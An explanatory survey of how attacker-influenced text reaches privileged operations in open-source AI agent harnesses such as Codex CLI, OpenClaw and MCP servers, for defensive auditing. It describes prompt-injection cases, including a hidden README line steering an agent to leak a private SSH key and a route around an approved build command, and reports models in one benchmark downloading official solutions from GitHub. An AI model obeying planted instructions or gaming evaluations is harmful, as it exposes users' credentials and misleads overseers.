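# Security-relevant code paths in open-source AI agent systems

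## What makes a code path in an AI agent relevant to security

An AI agent combines a language model, which takes in and produces text, with a program that lets the model act. The program collects input, sends it to the model, reads the reply and carries out the actions it specifies, such as opening a file or running a command. When the program is open source, anyone can read its code. Security researchers and attackers both do so to trace how outside text, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code repository, might pass through the program and cause a command to run on the user's computer.

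Developers call the program around the model the harness. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) define an agent as model + harness and count everything except the model as harness, including the loop that keeps the model working, the tools, the permission checks and the handling of memory. They read the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest harness, the research system mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python and one tool, while the largest products reach a million lines.

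A harness also differs from a framework such as LangChain, which is a library that developers import to build their own agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference matters for security. A developer who uses a library decides what the finished program may do. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people connect to their files, messaging apps and online accounts, is instead a complete program that runs with all the privileges of whoever starts it.

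A model can only propose a command, as OpenAI explains in a post about its own agent tooling. Other software has to execute it, so the model cannot damage a computer on its own. A harmful action therefore passes through ordinary code before it runs, whatever led the model to propose it, and a developer can put a check in that code.

### Coding agents and API agents

A tool is an operation that the harness lets the model request. Agents fall roughly into two families according to the tools they offer.

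A coding agent works through files and a shell, the program that runs text commands. According to the survey *Terminal Agents* (2026), such an agent can inspect directories, edit files, install software, launch processes and reach remote systems. An API agent works through typed calls to services, each with a name and a fixed set of arguments, such as a ticket's title and priority. Many agents get these calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. A separate program, the MCP server, sends the harness a list of its tools and runs them on request.

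*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (Malik, Talasu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) compares reading the same file through a shell and through MCP. Through a shell, the model writes `cat notes.md`. Through MCP, it requests a tool named `read_file` with the argument `path: notes.md`. The results are nearly the same, but the shell tool would also have accepted a command that deletes or uploads the folder, whereas `read_file` can only read. Malik and colleagues conclude that shell access is all-or-nothing and that MCP confines an agent to the operations a server declares. Their comparison somewhat favours MCP because they assume an unrestricted shell and a properly configured server. A typed call also constrains less than it seems to, because the type of `path` is "string", which allows the location of the user's private key as well as `notes.md`.

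*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much more an agent can do with a shell. It compares agents on business software tasks, some with ready-made MCP tools and some with only a terminal and a file system. When asked to order an iPad, the MCP agent found it in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering, so it filed a support ticket. After getting error messages, the terminal agent wrote its request to a temporary file, tried other web addresses and placed the order. With both using Claude Opus 4.6, the terminal agent completed 78.7% of all tasks and the MCP agent 39.2%.

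Users want that resourcefulness, but it makes the system harder to defend, because an agent that can compose requests its designers never listed can also compose harmful ones. The experiment also shows that the families overlap, since the terminal agent worked by calling APIs. Even a few tools can give an agent broad access. One MCP server in the study offered only 7 tools, compared with another's 83, but those 7 could create, read, change and delete records of every type. An attacker can use the whole tool surface, which includes the tools, the arguments they accept and the resources they can touch.

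### One request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small request through Codex CLI, OpenAI's open-source coding agent. A user, here called Ana, asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to her project's README. The table lists the stages, mostly using Zhang and colleagues' component names.

| Stage | What happens | In Ana's request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | Text reaches the harness | Ana types her request |
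| Prompt builder | Code joins instructions, tool definitions and input into one prompt | The prompt also holds the working folder and the sandbox rules |
| Model reply | The model returns an answer or a tool request | It requests the shell tool with `cat README.md` |
| Parser | Code extracts the tool's name and arguments | `shell`, `cat README.md` |
| Tool dispatcher | Code finds the function behind that name | The function that starts a shell command |
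| Permission check | Code allows the call, refuses it or asks the user | The read may go ahead |
| Operation | The function acts on the computer | The command prints the README |
| Result | Code adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again | The model now has the README and can request an edit |

The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. Bolin notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, so the permission check may run hundreds of times before Ana reads anything.

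Now give the agent a dedicated file-reading tool that should stay inside the project folder, `/home/ana/project`. A first attempt in Python might look like this:

```python
def read_file(path):
    return open(os.path.join(FOLDER, path)).read()
```

The function works for `README.md`, but it doesn't check that the path stays inside the folder. Given `../.ssh/id_ed25519`, it follows the two dots to the parent folder and returns the private key Ana uses to log in to other machines. An absolute path such as `/etc/passwd` also leads outside the folder, because `os.path.join` discards the folder when the second part starts with a slash.

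```python
def read_file(path):
    full = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(FOLDER, path))
    if os.path.commonpath([full, FOLDER]) != FOLDER:
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full).read()
```

The second version follows any links to find the path's real location and rejects the path if that location is outside the project folder. A simpler check that only tests whether the full path begins with `/home/ana/project` would also admit `/home/ana/project-old`. One that ignores links would admit a link inside the folder that points outside it. The second version can still be bypassed if another process can swap a file for a link between the check and the `open`.

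A model might request Ana's private key because of an instruction in the README. Anyone who can contribute to the project can add a line, hidden from readers of the formatted page, saying that diagrams must include the contents of `../.ssh/id_ed25519`. The first time the agent runs `cat README.md`, that line enters the prompt.

### Attacker-influenced data, privileged operation, guard

A security-relevant path leads through the code from data an attacker can influence to a privileged operation, meaning an action with real effect such as running a command, writing a file, sending data or using a credential. The path should include a guard, a check that must pass before the operation goes ahead. In the example, the attacker can influence the README, the privileged operation is reading a file with Ana's rights, and the guard is the folder comparison, which the first version of the function lacks.

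Zhang and colleagues arrived at much the same three parts when they audited OpenClaw. Wherever data crossed from one trust zone into another, they asked what part of it an attacker controls, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands between the two. They then sorted runtime flaws into five categories on this basis. An auditor who answers the third question has a particular place in the source code to examine.

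Many code paths do not meet this definition. Codex has a planning tool that only updates a list of intended steps, so controlling that list does not by itself let an attacker change anything else on the computer. A settings file that only the user can edit leads to privileged operations, but an attacker cannot change it unless another code path lets the agent write to it.

A guard can also be in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues describe a loader that runs an add-on's setup code before the permission check, and a dispatcher that resolves a tool's path outside the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain the tool. According to Bolin, Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers run outside it and have to enforce their own limits. Two tools that look alike in the model's list may therefore have different guards.

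### Why model output counts as attacker-influenced

A prompt injection is text planted in data that the model then treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this differs from older attacks that hide commands in data. With a parameterised query, a database engine never interprets what a visitor typed into a form as a command. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way, because its prompt is one sequence of text from which it predicts what comes next.

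An agent adds to the problem at every step. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents the agent's loop as an algorithm in which the harness appends each tool result to the same list of messages that holds the system's instructions and the user's request. The model's next output depends on the whole list, so an attacker who wrote any part of it may have influenced that output, and the code that receives the output has no reliable way to detect this.

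David C therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its privileges. The worst case to plan for is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. Pirch and colleagues reach the same position by comparing the model to the user of an operating system, which should stay secure even though the user may fall for a phishing email at any time.

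Models have become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is still weaker against attacks hidden in content that agents process. These succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, compared with about 0.05% for attacks made directly through chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

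These low rates reduce risk, but an attacker can often try again. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 23 attempts. By contrast, the folder check in `read_file` refuses `../.ssh/id_ed25519` every time, regardless of the README's text. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these attacks closely, was impressed by a case in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed, but still advised against deploying a system where one success could do irreversible damage.

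### Ordinary bugs, run with the user's authority

The missing folder check is an old kind of mistake, listed as CWE-22, path traversal, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard numbered list of kinds of software flaw. Zhang and colleagues give other familiar examples from agents. A parser that evaluates a model's argument as program code may have CWE-94, code injection. A loader that unpacks a downloaded file in Python's pickle format, which can run code during unpacking, may have CWE-502.

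The same bug can do more harm in an agent than in a website because the agent may run with all of its user's permissions. Path traversal in a photo-gallery website exposes the files that the web server's account can read, which a careful administrator keeps to a minimum. In an agent on a user's laptop, it exposes whatever the user can read. Zhang and colleagues add that every stage of a local agent, from prompt builder to permission check, runs with the same privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in any one stage. An outer boundary can still limit the damage, and the same bug might do little harm inside a container with no credentials and no network access.

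Third-party skills give attackers more ways to reach an agent. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to gain an ability. The model reads the instructions and chooses tools as it goes, rather than the harness executing them like a program. Pirch and colleagues observe that one skill can therefore lead to different tool calls depending on the task and the surrounding text. A malicious skill can do harm through its text, which enters the prompt, and through any scripts, which may reach the shell.

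When maintainers learn of a flaw, they usually publish an advisory that describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. Most advisories include a severity rating, often a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, where 9 and above is critical. The score rates one flaw under stated assumptions, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) number classifies it. Neither shows how many other code paths lead to the same operation.

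### Measuring an attack surface

An older line of research tried to put a number on a whole system's exposure. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed the metric at Carnegie Mellon University, and Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, applied it to two mail servers and two file-transfer servers. They define the attack surface as three sets of resources that an attacker can use to send data into a system or get data out:

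- M, the methods (functions) through which data enters or leaves
- C, the channels an attacker can connect to, such as a network socket
- I, the untrusted data items that persist between runs, such as files

Simply counting them would mislead, since a function that runs with administrator rights is worth more to an attacker than one without. So each resource gets a weight, its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker must spend to gain access to it. The measurement is a triple of sums:

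⟨ Σ der(m) over M, Σ der(c) over C, Σ der(i) over I ⟩

where der is that ratio. With invented numbers, let a method that runs commands as Ana have damage potential 4 and a weather lookup 1. Let effort be 1 if anyone may call the method and 4 if it requires Ana's login. The command method contributes 4/1 = 4 when open to everyone and 4/4 = 1 behind the login, the same as an open weather lookup.

Manadhata and colleagues say their metric is for comparing similar systems, such as two versions of one server. It does not measure code quality, so a system with a large attack surface may have fewer bugs than one with a small surface. However, any bugs in the system with the larger surface are likely to be easier to exploit and to cause more harm. The metric also excludes side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from information such as timing.

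The metric's effort term also fits agents poorly. It is based on the access rights an attacker needs, so the command method counts as well protected because it requires Ana's login. But the model that reads the planted README is already working in Ana's session, so the attacker needed only the right to edit a README. The definition does allow for indirect entry points, which are methods that receive outside data from another method. Manadhata and colleagues had no tool that could find these automatically, and agents make them harder to find because a model reads one piece of text and writes a different one. The link between the README and the command does not appear as a function call anywhere in the source.

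### Twelve pairs or three guards

The metric adds up resources, but a developer has to guard the routes from inputs to privileged operations. Suppose an agent takes in chat messages, web pages, repository files and results from an MCP server, and can perform three privileged operations: run a command, write a file and send data. Any of the four inputs may influence any of the three operations, which gives up to 12 routes. If the developers check each route separately, with one check in the web-page code for commands and another there for file writes, for example, they may have 12 checks to write and keep correct. They need only three if every route must pass a check at the operation itself.

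The gap widens as the agent grows. With m inputs and n operations, the first design has up to m × n pairs, while the second has n guards. Adding a fifth input, such as email, creates as many as three new pairs in the first design but requires no new guards in the second.

The smaller number applies only if there are points that every route must pass. Operating systems come close to meeting that condition. Pirch and colleagues note that on a Unix-like system almost any attempt to read stored data goes through a single system call, `read`, with memory mapping as the exception. Agents typically offer many ways to reach the same file: a dedicated tool, `cat`, `grep` or `sed` in the shell, or a program that came with a skill. If Ana's agent has a guarded `write_file` tool and also a shell, then `echo text > file` writes to disk without passing the guard. The guard on commands would therefore have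 to cover writing and sending as well. Inspecting the command's text is unreliable because one command can start another. A sandbox that limits the running process is more dependable.

Guards at the operation also have drawbacks. Unless the harness records where a request came from, a request to write a file may look the same there whether Ana or the README prompted it. A mistake in one of three shared guards also opens up to four routes, compared with one route for a mistake in one of twelve guards. But three functions are few enough for one person to read closely and test with hostile input, and nobody has to remember to write a new check each time the agent gains another source of text.

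## Tools, runtime models and code size in the source code of agents

Agents that do much the same job can differ in the tools they give the model, whether they run as one program or several, and the size of their source code, which ranges from a few thousand lines to more than a million. Each difference can change how many security-relevant paths an agent has or what an attacker can reach through them.

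### Eleven harnesses compared

Barbaste and colleagues examined the code of one version of each of eleven harnesses, usually the July 2026 release, along the same seven dimensions. Eight of the systems were also in the study's April edition, so they could see what had changed in three months of development. They did not rank the systems or search them for vulnerabilities.

Ten of the eleven agents have public source code. The eleventh, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is not open source, so Barbaste and colleagues read a snapshot that has circulated since its source was exposed in March 2026. The version that users ran in July may differ.

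The seven dimensions correspond to seven subsystems: the loop that alternates between model and tools, the connection to the model, the tools, memory and context, safety and permissions, the coordination of sub-agents, and extensibility. The boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a comparison of five harnesses, divides each into 8 to 13 subsystems. The tools contain most of the privileged operations, and the permission code contains most of the guards. The other subsystems matter for security because they move text. Memory, for instance, can carry text from one session into the prompt of a later one, and the extension system loads material that strangers wrote. Nine of the eleven harnesses accept skills in the common format, and eight connect to MCP servers.

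The table gives the main figures from Barbaste and colleagues, ordered by size.

| System | Built-in tools | Lines of code (approx.) | Process arrangement | Sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mini-SWE-agent | 1 (a shell) | 5,000 | Local process | Optional: Docker and others |
| Aider | 13 edit formats | 20,000–40,000 | Local process | None |
| Mistral Vibe | 12+ | 20,000–40,000 | Local process | None |
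| Pi | 7 | 80,000–110,000 | Local process | None built in |
| OpenHands | 25+ | 80,000–110,000 | Controller plus separate workspace | Docker, Apptainer or remote |
| Claude Code | 43 | 500,000+ | Local process | Optional, from the operating system |
| OpenClaw | 109+ | 500,000+ | Permanent gateway | None |
| OpenCode | 17 | 578,000 | Client and server | None; permission rules only |
| Gemini CLI | 35+ | 600,000+ | Local process | Linux, macOS and Windows |
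| Hermes | 69 | 642,000 | Local process or gateway | Depends on where commands run |
| Codex CLI | 25–30 | 1.1 million | Local process, optional server | Linux, macOS and Windows |

Barbaste and colleagues give the line counts only as orders of magnitude, since a line of Rust is not equivalent to a line of Python and counting conventions vary. Even the smallest figure depends on what is counted. The 100 lines that mini-SWE-agent is known for are the agent itself, including its loop, while the whole source tree has about 5,000.

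*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) is a similar comparison of thirteen open-source coding agents ("scaffold" is another word for harness). Rombaut chose them from 22 candidates, keeping agents that were built for coding, had readable source and were not near-duplicates of one another. The requirement for readable source excluded Claude Code. Rombaut described the agents along twelve dimensions, with a file and line number for each claim. The dimensions fall into three layers: how the agent decides what to do next, how it reaches code and other programs, and how it manages memory and models. Rombaut worked alone, using language models to navigate the code and checking their observations against the source. Six of the thirteen agents are also in Barbaste and colleagues' set. Most of the others are research systems that fix reported bugs automatically.

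Rombaut found that the agents vary most in areas such as memory and least in what they can do to a computer. Every agent that lets the model choose its own actions can read, search, edit and execute code. An attacker who gains control of the model's output in any of these agents can therefore attempt the same basic kinds of operation. The agents differ in how far each operation reaches and which guards restrict it.

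### Why a tool count misleads

The number of tools an agent has is not a reliable measure of its exposure. Rombaut's counts range from 0 to 37, and three of them show why.

Aider has no tools that the model can call. The user chooses the files, and the model writes its edits as text. The harness then extracts those edits, writes them to disk, and runs a linter and the project's tests, so code that the model wrote may run. AutoCodeRover, a research system for repairing bugs, gives its search phase eight tools, all of which only search or read code. mini-SWE-agent has one tool, a shell, through which the model can do anything the surrounding account or container allows. AutoCodeRover's eight tools therefore give an attacker less to work with than mini-SWE-agent's shell.

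Tool counts for the same agent can also differ between studies. Rombaut lists at least 9 tools for OpenHands and 17 for Gemini CLI, whereas Barbaste and colleagues list at least 25 and 35. Some of the gap may come from the later versions that Barbaste and colleagues read, and some from different decisions about what counts as a separate tool. To make comparison fairer, Rombaut also groups tools into categories such as read, search, edit and execute. An agent that splits one ability into six tools then no longer appears to have more abilities, but the categories ignore scope, so a tool that reads only the project folder is grouped with one that opens any file on the disk.

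The set of tools can also change during a session. Codex CLI rebuilds it for every request to the model, adding any tools from newly connected MCP servers. Barbaste and colleagues describe how Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, can hide most of its tools from a count. When the descriptions of external tools would fill more than 10% of the model's context window, Hermes replaces them with three general tools that search for a tool, describe it and call it. The list given to the model then has three entries where there may have been a hundred, but the model can still call every tool they replace.

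Auditors also cannot rely on a tool's description to establish which checks its code performs. According to the description OpenCode gives the model, its edit tool returns an error if the model has not first read the file. Barbaste and colleagues looked for code that tracks whether the model has read the file and found none.

### Shell, typed tools and MCP tools

An unrestricted shell tool takes a single string argument, which is a program, so checking it requires interpreting the shell's language at least as well as the shell does. This takes considerable work. OpenCode, for example, parses each command with grammars for Bash and PowerShell, resolves the paths that file commands mention, and asks the user for approval when a path leads outside the project. To decide what "always allow" covers, it uses a dictionary of about 130 entries that give the number of words that identify a command.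 The entry for `git` is two, so choosing "always allow" for one `git commit` command allows later commands that match `git commit *`.

Even a correct parser cannot determine what a command will do. Suppose Ana permanently approves `npm run build`, which compiles her project. `build` refers to a script in the project's `package.json`, which the agent can edit. A planted instruction could cause the agent to change that script and then run the approved command. Both steps look ordinary, and the command still matches the text Ana approved.

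Typed tools avoid this problem by giving each operation its own handler, the function that carries it out, but this spreads the checks across many handlers. In Claude Code, each of the 43 tools declares its own validation and permission check. If the tools average three arguments each, there are 129 arguments in total, and any that names a file, an address or a command may need its own rule. A mistake like the missing folder check in `read_file` can go unnoticed in one handler even when the other 42 are correct.

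*My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a way to find MCP server tools that can read files outside their intended folder. The method traces a tool's path argument to the file operation it controls and infers which folder the tool should stay in. It then calls the tool and checks whether the response contains the contents of a planted file. One flaw in a shared helper function can affect several tools, and correcting it fixes them all, so the number of flaws need not rise with the number of tools.

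MCP tools have the same typed form, but someone else usually writes the handler. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes tool integration a supply-chain problem, because independently written services, some from untrusted parties, replace functions bundled with the agent.

| | Unrestricted shell | Built-in typed tools | MCP tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
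| What needs checking | One string containing a program | Every argument of every tool | Every argument, plus the server itself |
| What carries out the call | The shell and any installed program | Handlers in the harness | Handlers in another program |
| What limits the reach | The account or sandbox | Each handler's checks | The server's checks and its credentials |
| How the surface grows | With each program installed | With each release of the harness | With each server the user connects |

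Typed tools narrow an agent's reach only if they replace its shell. Pi has seven tools and OpenCode seventeen, but both include a shell, so the other tools mainly add convenience and more handlers. Rombaut found one agent, Prometheus, that gives the model different tools at different steps. The step that verifies a repair can only run commands, and one of the steps for writing a test for the bug can only read files. If an injected instruction arrives during that read-only step, the model has no tool for running commands, although the injected text may still influence a later step.

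### What measurements of MCP servers have found

Researchers have examined more MCP servers than harnesses, partly because so many of these servers exist. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracks 177,000 public MCP tools.

*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025), an early measurement, searched MCP server code for calls to sensitive system functions. It contrasts these servers with phone apps. Android and iOS isolate each app and check its permissions while it runs, but an MCP server on a laptop often runs with high privileges and can read arbitrary files or open network connections without the user noticing, even when the tool's stated purpose requires neither.

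A researcher at the security company Rapid7 collected servers that ran and sorted the tools they offer to the model by capability: file access, web requests, database queries, running local programs, chaining other tools, and read-only searches. Running arbitrary code was the least common capability, and most servers posed little risk on their own. This is encouraging for an agent whose only tools come from such servers, but less so for a coding agent that already has a shell.

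Rapid7 found that combining tools increases risk. A tool that fetches web pages and a tool that writes files may each be harmless, but together they can put an outsider's text into a file that another program trusts. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, states more generally that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools. If Ana connects one server that reads files and another that sends web requests, the pair can leak her private key even though neither could do so alone, so reviewing each server separately would miss the risk.

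Some servers also have ordinary bugs. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) searched the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Of 116 matching entries, 35 concerned open-source MCP servers, and the full collection came to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. A "taint-style" flaw is a security-relevant path with a missing or faulty guard. Because the collection starts from known flaws, it cannot show what share of all servers have one.

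Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, sent MCP's opening message to 28,715 addresses found through search engines for internet-connected devices and services. They got valid replies from 7,973, of which 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without requiring a password or key. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, from which any visitor could retrieve over 5,000 records.

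The protocol's history may explain part of this. The first MCP specification, in November 2024, required no authentication for remote servers, because developers mainly used MCP to connect programs on one machine. The March 2025 revision introduced a mandatory framework based on OAuth, a standard that lets one service act on a user's account at another.

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. These were only about 5% of the OAuth servers they had found, and all of them let new client programs register automatically. That feature was flawed in 96.6% of them, so servers that register clients by hand may have fewer problems or different ones.

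*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a smaller scan from July 2026, which found about 640 active servers, audited 414 and recorded authentication deficiencies in 380 (92%). This percentage and Zhou and colleagues' 40.55% probably measure different things. *Exposed by Design* distinguishes servers that require no credential from those that lack OAuth but may use some other method, so "deficiency" seems to be a wider category than Zhou and colleagues' "no authentication". The 40.55% figure is more relevant to how many remote servers a stranger can use.

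### Runtime models

The same tools can be more or less exposed depending on how the agent runs. Harnesses run agents in four basic ways, which developers often combine. These differ mainly in whether the agent has a listener (a program waiting for connections), which credentials it keeps, and what separates its processes from each other and from the rest of the computer.

| Runtime model | Listener | Credentials within reach | Boundaries |
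| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local process | None needed | The user's files, keys and environment | None between the agent and the user's account |
| Client and server | A local or remote port | The same, plus saved sessions on the server | Separates the interface from the agent |
| Permanent gateway | A port open at all times, plus message channels | Model keys and logins for every connected account | Few, if one process does everything |
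| Container | Sometimes one inside the container | Whatever the user passes in | Separates commands from the host computer |

mini-SWE-agent, Pi and Aider run as local processes that the user starts and closes. They don't need to listen for connections, so an attacker has to get text into something the agent reads. After that, little limits what the attacker can do. Each command the agent starts is a separate process, but it runs under the same account and normally inherits the agent's environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. To reduce this exposure, Gemini CLI removes variables that look like secrets before it runs each command. Rombaut lists mini-SWE-agent's use of a fresh shell for every command as a form of isolation. The fresh shell stops one command's settings from affecting the next, but doesn't restrict which files a command can open.

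MCP servers can follow the same pattern. In the arrangement Zhou and colleagues call stdio, the agent starts the server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output, so no network port or login is needed. The server is then inside the agent's trust boundary, and a malicious or faulty server can misuse the user's permissions.

OpenCode runs the agent on a server, separate from the clients that display it, which can be a terminal, web page or editor. Each client receives the same stream of events from the server. This split lets developers enforce permissions once, on the server, rather than in every client. However, another program might also connect to the server and give the agent instructions, so the server has to check who is connecting. OpenCode stores all messages and tool outputs in a database so that users can resume a session. If the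 agent prints a key, a copy may remain in the database after the session ends.

A permanent gateway runs continuously and accepts work from messaging apps and other services. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw as a single long-running process that combines the gateway, the model's control loop and the tools. OpenClaw stores access keys unencrypted in a settings file, so a path traversal flaw could expose the credentials for every service the agent uses. A stranger who can message the gateway may be able to trigger such a flaw without waiting for the user to begin a task.

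OpenClaw's gateway is meant to accept connections only from the computer it runs on, but users often expose it to the internet by misconfiguring Docker or running it on a rented server. Li and colleagues cite checks from late March 2026 that found more than 500,000 reachable instances, of which over 15,000 had known flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. These figures are second-hand, and a reachable instance may still require a login.

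A gateway can also have security controls that a local program lacks. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenClaw assigns permissions to each connection, limits the rate of requests and requires approval before an unknown sender can talk to the agent. A local process needs none of this code because it has no remote callers, so much of a gateway's additional security code protects remote access that the gateway itself introduces.

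A container gives commands their own view of the file system, so they can't reach `../.ssh/id_ed25519` unless the user has made that folder available. Five of the thirteen agents Rombaut studied rely on Docker containers. OpenHands runs a small web server inside the container, and a controller outside sends it commands. This keeps the controller's files away from the commands but adds another interface to protect.

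A container needs a network rule to stop data from leaving, because an agent that can fetch an answer from a website can usually send a file to one. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran each attempt at a coding benchmark in a container. Early runs allowed web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official solution from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked everything except the connection to the model.

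Hermes skips its checks for dangerous commands when it runs them in a container, because they can normally damage only the container. It keeps the checks on if the user has shared a folder from the host computer with the container, since deleting that folder's contents would delete the real files.

### Total, reachable and enforcing code

Code size is the least direct of these measures. More code gives developers more places to make mistakes, but an attacker can only use a mistake that attacker-influenced data can reach. It helps to separate three quantities:

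- total lines, meaning everything in the source tree
- reachable lines, meaning code that runs on data an attacker can influence
- enforcing lines, meaning code that decides whether a privileged operation may go ahead

Comparing agents by total lines of code partly compares their user interfaces. Barbaste and colleagues found that roughly three-fifths of OpenCode's non-test source consists of terminal, web and desktop clients and of SDKs, the libraries that other developers use to connect to it. If the same share applied to all 578,000 of its lines, about 230,000 would remain for the harness itself. Codex CLI's total of 1.1 million lines likewise includes more than 100,000 for server connections, plugins and a voice feature.

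Some client code is still relevant to security and should be counted. A web client displays text from the model, and a mistake there could let that text run as a script in the user's browser. Server connections are reachable by design. An accurate count requires tracing data through the program, which is difficult when the harness looks up tools by name and the model decides which one to call. Neither Barbaste and colleagues nor Rombaut attempted this tracing. Automated tools can help, though some analyses fail to finish on a large repository.

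A repository's total line count can also omit code that the agent depends on. mini-SWE-agent, Aider and OpenHands use the LiteLLM library to call different models, whereas Hermes and Pi contain their own code for this. Using a library makes a repository look smaller, but the library's code still runs with the agent's privileges.

The code that enforces restrictions is a small part of a harness, but having less of it is not always better. Hermes's approval module has about 3,200 lines, or 0.5% of its code. It blocks twelve kinds of catastrophic command even when the user has turned off all approval prompts, and it recognises 47 other dangerous patterns after undoing common disguises. Pi has no such module. Its developers argue that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary", and they supply an example extension of about 80 lines that asks before certain commands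 run. An auditor could read the extension in a few minutes, but a user who never installs it has no check on commands, and the path from the model to the shell is shorter and easier to attack.

mini-SWE-agent takes this to its limit. Its loop passes the model's command to a function that starts a shell, with limits on time, cost and the number of steps. Users can switch on a mode that asks for confirmation. There is very little code in which to find a bug, yet an attacker does not need a bug, because running any command is what the program is for. Safety depends almost entirely on the container or account around it.

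Agents do not appear to need a large harness to complete tasks. Liu and Han ran the same models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on a standard set of programming problems. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points on the main set of tasks, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that most of the code in the large products is for other purposes, including safety, convenience and extensions. A developer could therefore remove much of that code without lowering benchmark scores, but the scores would also not drop if a permission check were removed.

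### Whether smaller agents are safer

Research on conventional software gives some evidence that code size is related to security. Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities*, studied files in the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel. Of 28 measures of complexity, change history and developer activity, 24 distinguished files with known vulnerabilities from the rest in both projects. Compared with choosing files at random, prediction models using these measures would have reduced the number of files to inspect by over 71%, but the number of lines by only about 28%, evidently because the flagged files were longer than average.

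This evidence is about files within a project, where the same community writes and inspects all of them, so it does not show that a project with a hundredth of the code has a hundredth of the vulnerabilities. The measures that predicted vulnerabilities also included how often code changed and how many people changed it. Popular harnesses have more than two releases a day, according to work that Liu and Han cite, so by those measures agents should worry an auditor whatever their size.

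Nanobot is a personal assistant inspired by OpenClaw. According to its README, it has about 4,000 lines of core code, compared with more than 430,000 for Clawdbot, OpenClaw's original name. If code size were decisive for security, nanobot should have been far harder to attack than OpenClaw.

In February 2026, Tenable's *CVE-2026-2577* (2026) described a critical flaw in the component that connects nanobot to WhatsApp. The component opened a port on all the computer's network interfaces and accepted connections without authentication. Anyone who could reach that port could read the user's incoming messages and send messages in the user's name. MITRE's *CVE-2026-2577* (2026), the official record, lists every version before 0.1.3.post7 as affected.

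The repair left a second flaw in the same component, which OSV's *CVE-2026-35589* (2026) reports with a severity of 8.0. The port now accepted connections only from the user's own computer, but that included connections from the user's web browser. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data. They don't apply that rule to WebSockets, the type of connection nanobot used, so the server itself must refuse connections from other sites. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-35589* (2026), any website the user visited could therefore connect to the component and take over the WhatsApp session. The developers fixed this in version 0.1.5, and the advisory appeared in April, two months after the first. A third flaw, CVE-2026-33654, was reported in March and involved prompt injection through incoming email.

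OpenClaw had the same type of flaw as the second one. Li and colleagues describe how a malicious web page could connect to OpenClaw's local gateway through a WebSocket and take over the agent. One program had about a hundred times as much code as the other, but both had a local listener that trusted whatever connected to it. In this case, the runtime model predicts the flaw much better than the line count does. The advertised line count may not include the faulty code, since it covers the "core agent" and the WhatsApp component is in a separate directory.

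Counts of known flaws are also an unreliable measure of which agent is safer. Li and colleagues report more than 100 tracked advisories for OpenClaw by April 2026 and three CVE entries for nanobot, so OpenClaw's total is over thirty times higher. Dividing by the advertised line counts reverses the ranking, with about 0.23 flaws per thousand lines for OpenClaw and 0.75 for nanobot. OpenClaw was the most-starred software project on GitHub and attracted many more researchers, so its flaws were more likely to be found. The two line counts may also cover different parts of the programs.

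No published study appears to have measured how code size correlates with vulnerabilities across agents. Chen and colleagues reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, of which 11 covered attacks, 12 covered defences and only 3 were audits. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) compares related agents, but by how often attacks succeed, which depends on the model as well as the harness.

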